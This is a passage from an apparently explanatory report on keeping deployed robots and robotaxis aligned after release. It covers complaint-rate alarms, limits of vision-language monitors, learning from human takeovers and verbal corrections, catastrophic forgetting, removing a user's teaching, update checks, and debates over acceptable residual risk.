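With μ = 2, the chance of 5 or more is about 5%, so the company would see such a week two or three times a year even if nothing had changed. But if 5 more arrive the next week, the total is 10, compared with an expected 4. The chance of 10 or more in two weeks is 0.8%, so the update is now worth investigating.

Cumulative-sum detection applies this reasoning every week. The company keeps a running score C, adds each week's complaints x, and subtracts an allowance a little above the normal rate. The score never goes below zero:

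C(new) = max(0, C(old) + x − 3).

Here the allowance is 3, halfway between the usual 2 complaints a week and a doubled rate of 4. Suppose the alarm goes off when C reaches 4. The first week with 5 complaints raises C to 2, and the second raises it to 4, which sets off the alarm. If the second week had had only one complaint, C would have returned to zero. Subtracting the allowance each week keeps C from rising just because time passes. Sentinel's running total has no such subtraction, which is one way the length of a run can affect its result.

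The table compares this rule with two simpler ones, assuming that complaints follow the Poisson formula.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average time to notice a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more complaints in one week | 19 weeks | 2.7 weeks |
| 6 or more complaints in one week | 60 weeks | 4.7 weeks |
| Cumulative sum reaches 4 | 85 weeks | 4.2 weeks |

The cumulative sum does slightly better than the limit of six on both counts. It is most useful for detecting small, lasting increases, which may never produce a week with unusually many complaints. It assumes that complaints are independent, so one angry customer writing five times, or a news story that prompts others to write in, can trigger an alarm.

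The company also has to divide the number of complaints by exposure, the amount of opportunity for the event to happen. If the fleet grows from 1,000 robots to 2,500, the company should expect 5 complaints a week even if the robots' behaviour hasn't changed, and the allowance has to grow in proportion. As with the school buses, the number of encounters would be a better measure of exposure than fleet size, because each robot may handle twice as much paper in December because of wrapping paper.

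This matters more in a staged release. If only a tenth of the robots have the update, they would normally account for 0.2 of the 2 weekly complaints. Doubling their rate would raise the company's total to 2.2, too small a rise to notice. But two complaints in a week from the updated robots would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. Comparing updated robots with the others in the same week also removes much of the effect of seasons and holidays.

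A rise in a count doesn't show what caused it. According to the recall report filed with NHTSA, Waymo's engineers found the school-bus fault by investigating a rise in illegal passes. Somebody still had to examine individual events. A company that tracks 200 kinds of event, each with one false alarm every 85 weeks, will have to investigate more than two false alarms a week on average. It will also miss anything it doesn't count. Before the first family complained, the company in the example would have had no reason to count discarded drawings.

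### Tasks completed in a way nobody wanted

The household robot's monitor would probably not have raised an alert when the robot threw away the child's drawing. The paper looked familiar, the robot's successive plans were consistent, and the counter was getting clearer. A vision-language model given only the instruction "tidy up" would have rated the robot's progress as good. Training the monitor on task failures would probably not have helped, because it teaches the monitor to recognize failed tasks and this one succeeded.

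This is the main limit of such monitors, and it applies to physical safety too. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "unsafe success" for cases where a robot reaches its goal but causes a hazard. In the paper's example, a robot has to put a coffee can on a plate while a bottle is resting on the can. The robot moves the can and the bottle falls, but an ordinary test records a success because the can is on the plate. The benchmark detects such cases in simulation, where the program has access to the exact position of every object and every contact between objects. A robot in a kitchen has to work these out from its cameras.

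Many recorded successes are imperfect. *RoboGrade* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues, 2026) collected about 2,300 videos of real robots from 23 sources. Of the successful runs, 38.9% involved some harm, such as a collision or a spill, or at least one repeated attempt. We can't infer from this how often robots in homes do the same, because several of the sources were collected specifically to study failures.

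The researchers then asked 11 vision-language models to judge the videos. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, had a balanced accuracy of 89.7% in judging whether the robot completed the task. In judging whether harm was absent, minor or severe, it scored 57.1%, where guessing would give about 33%. It rarely reported harm where there was none, but it correctly classified only about a third of the clips with severe harm. Another AI model drafted the reference labels, and people reviewed about half of them, so some of the model's apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels. Even so, a company that used such a model to review its robots' work would find out much more reliably whether they finished their tasks than whether they caused harm.

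Training on different examples could help. The 2023 monitor that learned from takeovers could in principle learn to detect when a robot is completing its task in an unwanted way, because a supervisor can take over in those cases too. The monitor would then learn that supervisor's expectations, which may not include the value of a five-year-old's drawing. A company could also require the robot to ask before doing anything irreversible, such as throwing away an object it can't identify. That rule wouldn't have saved the drawing, because the robot had identified it as waste paper.

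### What outsiders see

People outside the company apply their own standards, so they can report problems that the company hasn't defined. They may also see events that the robot's software missed. If a car fails to recognise a school bus, its log may not show that it passed one, but a camera on the bus still records the car. Austin's school district used bus cameras to find violations that its bus drivers hadn't reported.

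Each group of observers sees only part of what happens. Police don't write tickets for legal behaviour, for example, even when it frightens people. Customers can describe what they disliked, but they complain mostly about what affects them. A pedestrian may not know whom to contact, though a phone number on the robot would help a little.

Two independent records can be compared to estimate how many events both missed. Suppose a company's logs contain 40 illegal passes, the school's cameras recorded 20, and 16 appear in both. The logs include 16 of the 20 passes that the cameras recorded, or 80%. If they include the same share of all passes, there were about 50, of which about 6 appear in neither record. This estimate is too low if both records tend to miss the same events, such as passes in heavy rain.

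### Where human helpers fit in

Many monitors end up calling a person, and the calls can add up quickly. Suppose 1,000 household robots each do 20 tasks a day. If 5% of tasks trigger a false alarm, the fleet would make 1,000 unnecessary calls a day. At three minutes each, these calls would take 50 hours of work, or more than six eight-hour shifts. At the 26.5% false-alarm rate that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured on unfamiliar tasks, the same fleet would need about 33 shifts a day to handle false alarms alone.

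Many calls can also arrive at the same time. A monitor that reacts to unfamiliar input may raise an alarm in every robot in a city on the first morning of snow, much as the San Francisco power cut caused hundreds of cars to request confirmation at once.

A helper who answers promptly can still be wrong, as when an assistant told a Waymo that a school bus had no active signals. Helpers see only what the robot sends them, and if nearly every alarm is false, they may get used to dismissing alarms. By occasionally slipping recorded cases with known answers into the queue, the company can measure how often helpers make mistakes and whether they make more when the queue is long. But the company must decide the right answers in advance, so this test can't reveal an expectation that the company has overlooked.

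## How can a robot in use learn from corrections, and what can the learning break?

When a helper takes control of a struggling robot and finishes its task, the helper also leaves a record of what the robot should have done. A company can train the policy on these records so that the robot does better next time. But training changes the whole policy, so it can also worsen behaviour that nobody had complained about.

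### From takeovers to training data

A policy that copies human demonstrations has few examples to follow once a small error takes the robot off course. DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", collects the missing examples by running the current policy and having an expert supply the right action for each situation it reaches, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains. Developers add these examples to the old ones, retrain the policy on everything and repeat. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced the method and tested it on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros.

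Supplying the right action for every moment is tedious. In a 2019 variant called HG-DAgger, a person just watches and takes control when the robot errs. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, built a complete working routine on this idea and named it Sirius:

1. Developers train a first policy on a small number of demonstrations.
2. The robot works while a person watches. The person takes over whenever the robot does badly or seems about to.
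3. The system stores every moment and labels it as a demonstration, a takeover, one of the 15 robot actions just before a takeover, or an ordinary robot action.
4. It gives each label a weight and trains a new policy on the weighted data, while the robot keeps working with the old one.
5. Developers try out the new policy and put it to work, and the next round begins.

The 15 actions before a takeover cover about two seconds, which is how long the operator took to react. The robot had probably already gone wrong by then, so Sirius gives these actions no weight. Takeovers are rare, but they show what to do in exactly the situations the robot can't handle, so Sirius makes them count for half of the training. Demonstrations keep their natural share, and ordinary robot actions fill the rest. The weight of each example is

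w = (share its label should have) / (share its label has in the data).

Suppose the stored data are 20% demonstrations, 65% ordinary robot actions, 5% actions just before a takeover and 10% takeovers. The weights are then 1 for demonstrations, 0.46 for ordinary robot actions, 0 for actions just before a takeover and 5 for takeovers, so a moment of takeover counts about 11 times as much in training as a moment of ordinary robot action.

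Liu and colleagues ran three rounds on two simulated and two real tasks, including packing coffee pods. The resulting policies beat the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on the real robot, and people had to take over less with each round. In one simulated task, the system kept only 500 of more than 3,000 recorded runs, discarding those with the fewest takeovers first, and did at least as well as when it kept them all.

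Only one operator supervised each task, so the robot learned that person's idea of when to step in. An operator who is nervous about speed may well teach the robot to be slow. Constant supervision also takes a lot of an operator's time, which is why the later version by Liu and colleagues uses a monitor on the robot to signal when it needs help. *ARMADA* (2025) reports that two updates cut the share of work done by people by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, although ARMADA's robots needed more help at the start.

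### What practice did for a large policy

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, applied a similar loop to a large vision-language-action model at the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Their method, RECAP, learns from takeovers and also from the robot's unaided attempts, good and bad. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network learns from these marks to predict how many steps the robot still needs. The system can then calculate the advantage of whatever the robot did over N steps:

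A = (predicted steps left before) − (predicted steps left after) − N.

If a robot folding a shirt has 100 steps left, and 80 left ten steps later, the advantage is 100 − 80 − 10 = 10. If it instead drops the shirt and has 130 left after those ten steps, the advantage is −40. The policy trains on all the data, with a label on each action that shows whether its advantage was above a threshold for that task. In use, the policy always receives the "positive" label, so it produces the kind of action that went with good progress. RECAP labels every human correction "positive" without calculating its advantage.

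After practice, the final model finished more than twice as many tasks per hour as before when making espresso and folding varied laundry, and failed about half as often. It succeeded in over 90% of attempts at every task except the varied laundry. When folding T-shirts and shorts, four robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds without human corrections, and their output per hour rose by 50%. In box assembly, each round had 600 unaided attempts and 360 with human takeovers. Output fell after the first round, but reached about twice its starting level after the second.

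One experiment resembles an expectation gap. The robot could fold a T-shirt but sometimes left the collar facing down. When the researchers counted that as a failure, RECAP largely removed the error with relatively little data.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) pooled the attempts of up to 96 robots. On a phone-packaging task, success rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, or from 25 failures to 2 in 120 test attempts with each policy. The tests used two robots that had contributed no training data. Experts had provided demonstrations and takeovers for the first policy. After that, people only reset the scene and marked each attempt as a success or a failure. When a robot failed, the system took up to three seconds of its observations from shortly before the end and searched all the robots' successful runs for the most similar moments. It then trained the shared policy more heavily on what those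 robots had done.

Pooling makes sense because, as *Learning While Deploying* (2026) argues, a single robot encounters only a small part of what a fleet does. But a shared policy also applies each lesson in homes where nobody asked for it. How attempts are marked as successes matters even more. The collar experiment worked because somebody had already decided that collars mattered. If a robot clears the counter and throws away a child's drawing, a busy employee may still mark the attempt as a success, and the whole fleet will then learn to copy it.

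### Correcting a robot in words

A takeover shows the robot what to do but not why, which a person can explain in words. According to *ESI* (2026), an earlier system called Yell At Your Robot used people's verbal corrections to improve the part of a policy that makes high-level decisions. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which uses a correction to change the robot's representation.

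Suppose a robot is carrying coffee across a desk and its user types, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" FLEX passes the sentence to a language model (GPT-4o in the experiments) for three operations:

- *Add.* The model judges whether the robot's existing features can explain the complaint. If they can't, it names a new one, such as distance to the laptop, and writes the code that computes it.
- *Generalise.* The model infers a broader intention, such as protecting electronics, and rewrites features to match, so that the robot will also avoid a phone.
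- *Mask.* The model goes through the features one by one and removes any that seem irrelevant, such as distance to a wooden bowl.

The sentence settles which features count, and demonstrations settle the weight of each one.

The researchers compared FLEX with a method that only adds features, a method that starts with a long list of features and only removes them, and a single request to the language model to rewrite the list. The table shows scores from simulated grid worlds, on a scale from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best.

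| Change the features needed | FLEX | Only adding | Only removing | Single rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalise | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

In a longer test, a simulated arm received five corrections in a row while the objects around it changed. FLEX learned the intended behaviour after one or two corrections and kept it. The other methods got worse as they received more corrections, partly because they accumulated irrelevant features.

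Twelve people then tried FLEX and the two methods limited to one operation, giving each method five typed corrections. They rated FLEX significantly higher than the adding method for task performance, understanding what they meant and avoiding unintended consequences. Only the difference in understanding was significant between FLEX and the removing method. The ratings for ease of use did not differ significantly.

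Teaching the robot was easier in the study than it would be at home, because participants saw the robot's path next to the ideal one and the researchers had told them which preference to teach. Participants watched a simulated arm because some rival methods produced erratic movements that might have been unsafe on a real one. The researchers later combined the participants' sentences with expert demonstrations on a physical arm, and FLEX again learned the intended behaviour by the end of the sequence.

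FLEX could help the family whose robot threw away the drawing. It might respond to "Don't throw away her drawings!" by adding a feature for children's drawings and widening it to cover anything the family has made. The robot's cameras would still have to recognise these things. FLEX also relies on the language model's common sense, which the paper says works for widely shared preferences but breaks down for personal or surprising ones. It is therefore more likely to work for a child's drawing, which most people would want to keep, than for used envelopes, which few people keep for shopping lists. FLEX also ignores words that show how much something matters, so "stay even further away from the laptop" has no more effect on the weights than "stay away from the laptop".

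Masking seems the riskiest of the three operations, because the bowl may be irrelevant while the robot carries coffee past it but matters when it is full of soup. FLEX kept its performance on earlier situations in the five-correction tests, but a household will produce far more than five corrections.

### Care providers as teachers

Most of these systems learned from experts or from people with a set goal. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which carers of older adults will teach a two-armed robot. The participants may be nurses, doctors and therapists, or relatives, friends and neighbours, and none will have experience in robotics or computer science. They will work in a real house on the Georgia Tech campus, without live help from a robotics expert.

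One group makes three visits, and the other skips the first. On the first visit, participants try to break household tasks into skills the robot can learn, then watch videos of how an expert did it. On the second, they teach the robot more tasks and get three kinds of feedback. A language model comments on their plan, the robot performs what it has learned, and an augmented-reality display shows the same movement without moving the robot's arms. On the third, they choose their own tasks and get the same kinds of feedback.

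Moorman and colleagues plan to compare how well each participant thinks the robot does with how well it really does, after every visit. If someone rates it at 80% and it scores 50%, the gap is 30 points. This gap would directly measure how accurate a teacher's predictive expectations are. Only the plan has been published, so it isn't known whether people's predictions improve.

Even good results will need careful interpretation, because the group that sees the training videos also gets an extra visit's practice. The researchers plan to adjust for the number of visits and the time spent, but it will be hard to separate the effect of the videos completely from that of the practice. Both groups receive the feedback on the later visits, so there is no comparison group without it. The study also tests the predictions of the people who teach the robot, and an older person the robot helps may make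 quite different predictions.

### Learning one thing and losing another

Catastrophic forgetting happens because a neural network uses the same adjustable numbers, its weights, for many skills. Suppose a policy had only one weight, w. Putting cups away works best with w = 1 and folding towels works best with w = 3, and the error on each task is the squared distance from its best value. If the robot can already put cups away and then trains only on towels, w moves from 1 to 3. The error on cups rises from 0 to 4, and the training does not correct it because the towel data includes no examples with cups.

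Developers have three usual remedies. The first is to replay old data, which means mixing stored examples of cups into the towel training. With an equal mix, w settles at 2 and the error is 1 on each task. The second is to limit changes by adding a penalty for moving weights that matter to old skills. Training then minimises

(w − 3)² + λ(w − 1)²,

where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 9, w moves only to 1.2. The robot still handles cups well, but it has hardly learned to fold towels. The third remedy is to give towels a separate module with its own weights, which avoids the conflict but means the robot has to know which module to use. Real policies have millions or billions of weights, so training can often find values that suit both tasks, provided that data from both are present.

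Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, measured forgetting on real robot arms. They taught a large policy, π0.5, five one-arm tasks in one run and five two-arm tasks in another. The tasks included stacking objects and folding clothes. The table shows the average final score out of 100, with partial credit for unfinished tasks.

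| Training | One-armed tasks | Two-armed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A separate policy for each task | 86.9 | 88.0 |
| One policy, all tasks together | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| One policy, tasks in sequence | 31.4 | 38.3 |
| One policy, tasks in sequence with replay | 97.2 | 97.2 |

Without replay, the robot averaged 99 points on the first four one-armed tasks just after learning them and 18 at the end. Replay prevented the loss and even beat training on all the tasks together with the same amount of computing. Storing 2% of the demonstrations was enough to avoid any average loss, while storing 0.2% led to a loss of about 9 points. The robot also had to revisit the stored data often enough. When only 5% of the training batches came from storage, scores on old tasks fell 21 points.

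People who teach a forgetful robot can't easily make up for its forgetting. In *How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?*, Ayub, Mehta and colleagues (2023) had 40 students teach a robot the names of 25 household objects over five sessions. With plain retraining, the share of objects the robot found fell from 52% in the first session to between 22% and 29% in later ones. With a method that stores a separate summary of each object, the share stayed at about 54%. By the last session, students with programming experience were showing the forgetful robot about 11 images of each object and the others about 3, but the programmers' robots were no more accurate. Only six of the 40 students retaught objects from earlier sessions, which is what the forgetful robot needed.

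Large policies may be less prone to forgetting than small ones. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) tested this in simulation. When 2% of the old data was stored and replayed during training, two large models lost roughly 10 to 20 percentage points of success on earlier tasks, while small policies trained from scratch lost 40 to 50. With 20% stored, the large models lost almost nothing. They still needed replay, though. Without it, they lost 70 and 75 points on one set of tasks, and a penalty on changing important weights barely helped (losses of 61 and 77 points). A few extra training steps restored lost skills, which suggests that much of the knowledge was still in the network.

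Zhu and colleagues think these simulated tests make forgetting look milder than it is, because the tasks are too alike, the models may have seen them in earlier training, and some tests set the robot's action scale using data from tasks it hasn't reached yet. Still, both studies found that replay works and that leaving it out does a lot of harm. Changing the type of training probably won't remove the problem. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) found that reinforcement learning also causes forgetting, though it studied models that answer questions about images, not robots.

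Testing a robot only in familiar scenes can miss forgetting. Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, trained a large policy on ten simulated tasks in sequence, replaying data from earlier tasks as it learned new ones. When they retested the earlier tasks in the familiar scenes, success changed by less than 4 percentage points on average in each of four sets of tasks. When they changed the lighting, the camera angle, the layout or the robot's starting position, success fell by 40 to 48 points in three of the sets and 16 in the fourth. Training on one or two new tasks often brought success in the changed scenes close to zero.

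The stored examples all came from the familiar scenes, so replay protected the skill only in those scenes. A household robot might learn to fold towels, pass a repeat of its old cup test, and then fail with cups when the family moves the table. Ruiz and colleagues found that the network still held useful information about the changed scenes, but in a form that a readout trained on familiar scenes couldn't use. Storing old examples from many different homes might help, though their experiments didn't test that.

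### Removing one person's corrections

Replay also preserves old teaching that somebody may want to undo. A person may move out, withdraw consent, or turn out to have taught the robot badly. In *Who Taught the Robot That?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) studied what an operator can do in such cases. They used two simulated tasks. In the first, a robot carries an object through a high or a low gap in a wall and puts it down on the other side. In the second, an arm with three joints lifts an object onto a shelf. Three users, A, B and C, take turns correcting the robot. In the first task, A prefers the low gap while B and C prefer the high one, and the users also disagree about where to put the object and how fast to move.

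The users are computer programs with fixed preferences. This is a serious limitation, because real people are inconsistent and change their minds, but it let the researchers run the whole history again without A to see exactly what removing A should achieve. An operator can't do this with real people, who won't repeat weeks of corrections.

Deleting A's corrections and retraining on the rest doesn't work well, because it mixes everyone's sessions together. The policy originally trained on the latest sessions last, which gave them more influence, and losing that order affects the people who stay. After retraining, the robot moved towards the preferences of whoever had come first in each round and away from everyone else's. When the researchers reversed the order of turns, the favoured user changed from A to C.

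Repeating the remaining training sessions in their original order solved the problem, provided that users had corrected the robot by taking over completely. The resulting robot differed from one that had never been trained with the removed user only as much as two runs of the same training differ from each other. To repeat the sessions, an operator needs a log of every correction, the order of the updates and the random numbers used in training.

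The method failed when users only nudged the robot. The researchers model a nudge as a mixture of the robot's action and the user's:

recorded action = (1 − α) × robot's action + α × user's action.

Suppose −1 means heading for the low gap and +1 means heading for the high one. A has taught the robot to go low, and B nudges it towards the high gap with α = 0.3. The recorded action is 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 1 = −0.4, which still points low. This action is logged as B's correction, so some of A's teaching remains after A's data is deleted. No method in the study fully removed A's teaching when the nudges were of medium strength. This matters for robot arms in homes, where people may find it more natural to push an arm a little than to take over.

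Other ways of removing a user damaged the robot for everyone. Deliberately worsening the policy's fit to the removed user's corrections lowered the arm's success rate from 76% to 54%. Giving each user a separate module and then deleting the removed user's module lowered it to 2%, because the modules had learned to work together. Repeating the sessions in order avoided this damage, but it requires a log of everyone's corrections, which is itself a privacy risk. Pathak and Krishna recommend deleting the removed user's records, and any saved policies trained on them, once the repeat is finished.

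The effects were small compared with the random differences between training runs, and the policies were tiny by current standards, so it isn't clear how a large model would behave.

Removal also doesn't help when two users disagree and both stay. In the delivery task, the policy receives only the positions of the robot, the object and the goal. These inputs don't identify the user, so the policy can't go low for A and high for B. Recognising people would let it do so, except when A and B are both in the room.

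### Mistaken and harmful teachers

Pathak and Krishna also added a user, H, who wanted the robot to put objects down in the wrong place. The arm succeeded in 92% of attempts at the start, 60% after learning from A and B, and 33% after learning from A, B and H. So even the well-meaning users, A and B, had made it worse at the task.

When H left and the others carried on, the habit of missing the target faded quickly because everyone else corrected it. The learned preference for H's gap lasted longer. When all the remaining users preferred the other gap, the extra share of trips through H's gap fell from 66 to 18 percentage points in two rounds, then levelled off at about 10. H's corrections were still in storage, and each new round of training replayed some of them. Deleting them cut the figure to about 1 point. A company that uses replay to prevent forgetting therefore needs a way to delete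 bad corrections from storage.

It isn't always possible to find the person whose corrections caused a problem. When one of three users was clearly harmful, that user could be identified from the log in 85% to 95% of runs. But when six users only had different tastes, retraining without each user in turn ranked their influence no better than counting their corrections did.

Most bad teaching is probably unintentional. In the study by Ayub and colleagues, ten of the 40 students gave at least two different objects the same name, and seven gave one object several names. One called a bowl "Plate", and another named the stapler "The Better Robot". *ROVE* (2026) reports that people who take over a humanoid robot often control it imperfectly, and that a policy trained to copy them can pick up their hesitation and mistakes. Sirius's weighting would make this worse, since it counts a clumsy takeover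 several times as much as a smooth movement by the robot.

Newer methods learn from corrections more selectively. ROVE trains a network to estimate how good each situation is and uses those estimates to learn from takeovers of mixed quality. *BEE* (2026) builds on the observation that people's corrections are consistent in some directions of movement and vary in others. When people guide a plug into a socket, they might all line it up the same way but push it in at different speeds. BEE keeps the policy close to the human corrections in the consistent directions and lets it learn its own movements in the others. On three real tasks and one simulated task, it succeeded in 91.2% of attempts, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods.

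These methods can also discard important corrections. Someone may take control of the robot to carry a hot pan slowly past a child, which adds steps to the task. A system that scores corrections only by progress could rate this as poor control. RECAP would keep the correction because it marks all corrections as good, but it would also keep a mistaken one. The robot can't tell whether the person was being careful or was just slow unless its representation includes the child.

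When many robots share one policy, a company could require similar corrections from several homes before changing it. That would stop one prankster from teaching every robot to throw knives. But it would also delay or block lessons that only a few people can teach, such as a wheelchair user's correction to a delivery robot that is blocking a kerb ramp.

### Checking an update before release

A learning robot needs a new check after every round of training, because the training can alter skills that nobody meant to change. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) describes a system that verifies the whole updated policy before adopting it. The system also revises its planning software's notes about the old policy, which may no longer be true of the new one.

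Checking the whole policy has most of the same limits as earlier testing. Suppose a household robot has 50 skills. If it completes 60 trials of one skill without a failure, developers can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 5% of the time. Testing all 50 skills this way takes 3,000 trials, or 100 hours of robot time at two minutes each, which ten robots could complete in a working day. But if each skill has a true failure rate of 1%, about 30 trials will fail, so a rule that allows no failures would reject every release. Developers therefore have to compare the new policy with the old one, and detecting a small decline takes many more trials. In the Sirius experiments, the researchers chose between five versions of a policy by testing each one five times. A version that works only 70% of the time has a 17% chance of passing all five trials.

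Rejecting every update that performs worse than the last can also block useful ones. A company with that rule would have rejected the first round of RECAP's box assembly, because output fell. The second round used more data and doubled output, though the company might still have been able to collect that data with the old policy.

Developers can check a new policy against stored takeovers, each of which contains what the robot saw and what a person did instead. They show the policy the same images and see whether it now chooses something similar, and they can run thousands of these checks overnight. They have to keep some takeovers out of training to find out whether the robot has learned the lesson or only memorised the example. The results from Ruiz and colleagues suggest that they should also vary the lighting, camera angle and layout, which requires a simulator or real trials. As with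 recorded drives, the recorded scene doesn't react to what the new policy does. If two users have corrected the same situation in opposite ways, the policy will fail one of the checks whatever it does.

A small first release tests the update in situations that nobody recorded. But as with robotaxis, a rare fault could take months to show up in a small part of the fleet, and by then the company will probably have trained several newer policies. Small releases can therefore reveal common faults in a learning robot, if somebody notices and reports them, but not rare ones.

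Rollback, which means returning to an earlier policy, limits how long a bad update can do harm. It is quick if the company has saved the old policy, but it also discards everything useful that the robot has learned since, and people who have adapted to the new behaviour will have to adapt again. The company must also remove the cause of the bad update from its stored data, or the next round of training may teach the robot the same thing, as H's leftover corrections did. With a complete log, a company could go back to the point before the bad session and repeat the later ones without it, which would keep most of the good lessons. Amin and colleagues start each round from the original pretrained model and train it on all the data collected for the task, instead of adding to the previous round's policy. They found that this helped to prevent drift.

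All these checks depend on the company releasing one policy to many robots. If each robot learns from its own family overnight, 1,000 homes will have 1,000 different policies, and nobody can run 3,000 trials on each. The company could change the weights only in central updates and allow simpler changes at home, such as edits to a list of features like FLEX's. A family could read such a list and see that the robot should now keep drawings, but they would still have to put a drawing on the counter to find out whether the robot recognises it.

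## How much misalignment after release is acceptable, and who decides?

No check before an update catches everything, so a company that releases a robot also decides, in effect, how much unwanted behaviour other people will have to live with. Suppose 1,000 household robots each do 20 tasks a day and do something seriously unwanted once in a million tasks. Together they do 20,000 tasks a day, so an incident will happen in somebody's home about every 50 days. Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) argue in *Acceptable Misalignment* that designers should work out the conditions under which such incidents are acceptable.

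The argument is about robots capable of open-ended learning, which keep acquiring skills that nobody listed in advance, but most of it applies equally to a robotaxi.

### From "impossible" to "acceptable"

The first premise is that nobody can fully align a robot with human values. One conceivable way is to build a robot that is itself a moral agent and chooses to act well, but that might require something like consciousness, and the robot's values could still differ from ours. The other way is to give the robot values to follow, and van Lier and colleagues see four obstacles to this. Somebody needs the authority to choose the values. A short list leaves a lot open to interpretation, while a long one may contain conflicts. Values change over time. Engineers may also be unable to express them, with all their exceptions, in a form a robot can use.

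Most of these obstacles show that alignment is hard, not that it is impossible. The best support for impossibility is that people disagree. No policy can satisfy both the pedestrian who wants a robotaxi to wait longer at a crosswalk and the passenger who wants it to go. But a theory about risk doesn't describe this case well. The company has chosen a driving style the pedestrian dislikes, and he will encounter it every time he crosses, not just in the rare event of a malfunction.

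The second premise, that incidents will keep happening, is hard to dispute for any large fleet.

The third claim is that maximising alignment is therefore not enough. The paper's better argument for this is that the most aligned robot anyone can build may still be too dangerous to release. The impossibility of perfect alignment doesn't by itself count against maximising, since a hospital can't prevent every infection but still tries to have as few as it can.

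Van Lier and colleagues add that a closely aligned robot can still learn something unacceptable. For example, a robot that mixes bleach with ammonia once in 1,000 tasks is worse than one that puts cups in the wrong cupboard 50 times. This is a good reason not to judge robots only by their number of mistakes, but a developer who weighted each mistake by its harm would reach the same verdict while still maximising alignment. Van Lier and colleagues also require developers to reduce risk as far as reasonably possible, so developers would have to maximise alignment as well as meet the threshold for release.

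### Limited, justified and open to revision

The paper's threshold applies to residual risk, the potential for harm that remains after developers have taken the available precautions. In the paper's main example, a playground, children will fall whatever the designer does, but the designer can keep the climbing frame low and the ground soft.

Residual risk is *limited* if there are credible bounds on the harm, taking into account its likelihood, severity and reversibility, the number and vulnerability of the people exposed, and whether small harms add up. The risk is *justified* if the decision to tolerate it can be defended publicly, which depends on who bears the risk, who has the power to accept it and who can get redress. The assessment must also stay *modifiable* as conditions change. For example, hotter summers have made some playground equipment hot enough to burn children, so a designer's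 earlier judgement that it was safe no longer holds.

Making mistakes reversible is probably the most useful safeguard for a household robot. If the robot kept waste paper in a tray for a week before recycling it, parents could take back a child's drawing that it mistook for waste. The delay would work even when the robot was confident and wrong, unlike a rule that it must ask about objects it can't identify.

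The paper gives no way to decide how much misalignment is too much. It points out that the risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute, leaves others to set the tolerance for risk, and that Article 9(5) of the EU's AI Act requires residual risk to be "acceptable" without fully settling how to judge it. But the paper's own standard, "credibly limited", doesn't give a number either. Two reasonable people could apply all three of its conditions to a rate of one illegally passed bus every two weeks and disagree about whether that is acceptable.

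### Four stages on the way to the home

The paper proposes a sequence of four stages, with the option of going back or stopping.

1. *System alignment.* Developers make the robot reliable, test it, and match its appearance to its abilities. They might remove eyes that can't see, or stop calling it a "friend". The humanoid robot Atlas has a different mismatch, because it looks human but can stand up in ways no human could.
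2. *Context alignment.* A group that includes practitioners, regulators, ethicists and other stakeholders considers one place and one role. It lists what could go wrong, judges how likely and severe each incident is, and accepts the risk, rejects it or asks for changes. It may also have the surroundings adapted to the robot.
3. *Normative alignment.* The robot learns in an organisation such as a museum or hospital, where several people can supervise it. They phase out unwanted habits and draw up an "authorized envelope" of what it may learn later.
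4. *Individual alignment.* Private owners get the robot, but it can learn only within the envelope. The rules would resemble those for pets, with licences for some robots, insurance, and a team that can remove a faulty one.

The proposal compares robots with animals throughout. People can live with dogs that don't share their values because they know roughly what a dog can and can't do. If people understood a robot in the same way, it wouldn't have to work out the right action in every case. The comparison is weaker for robots that share a policy, because an update can change them all overnight and one robot's bad habit can appear in 1,000 others.

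The third stage also seems less protective than it sounds. A hospital robot would have little chance to learn that loose paper on a kitchen counter may be precious, so the envelope could permit throwing it away. Hospitals also don't necessarily treat everyone's objections equally. In the Danish basement, the kitchen staff were meant to benefit, while the porters were stuck behind the robots. Van Lier and colleagues accept that the expert group will miss some incidents, and leave open who would oversee the stages and what laws would enforce them.

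### Accepting a risk for somebody else

Someone who buys a household robot can accept the risk that it will break their own dishes, but it is much less clear that they can accept a risk on a visitor's behalf. No company can ask every pedestrian in a city for permission, and requiring every bystander's consent would also rule out ordinary cars. Some institution therefore has to decide for bystanders, as governments do when they set speed limits.

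The paper draws on the philosopher Behnam Taebi's distinction between social acceptance and ethical acceptability. People may put up with a technology because they lack information or have no realistic alternative, but that doesn't make its risks acceptable. So even if a street full of people walk calmly past delivery robots, that is weak evidence that the robots are acceptable to a wheelchair user.

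The Waymo cases show why it matters who has the power to refuse a risk. Austin's school district could speak for the children and had video of the cars passing its buses, but it could only ask Waymo to stay off the roads at certain hours, and Waymo declined. Waymo's Safety Board had the data and the power, but parents didn't choose its members. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits that driverless cars need there, so it could refuse, and in November 2026 it did so for freeways. A public regulator with that power seems the best of the three to accept or refuse a risk on bystanders' behalf. It still relies heavily on the company for information, and it may not hear from the people who have the least time to complain.

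### Can safety wait until the robot works?

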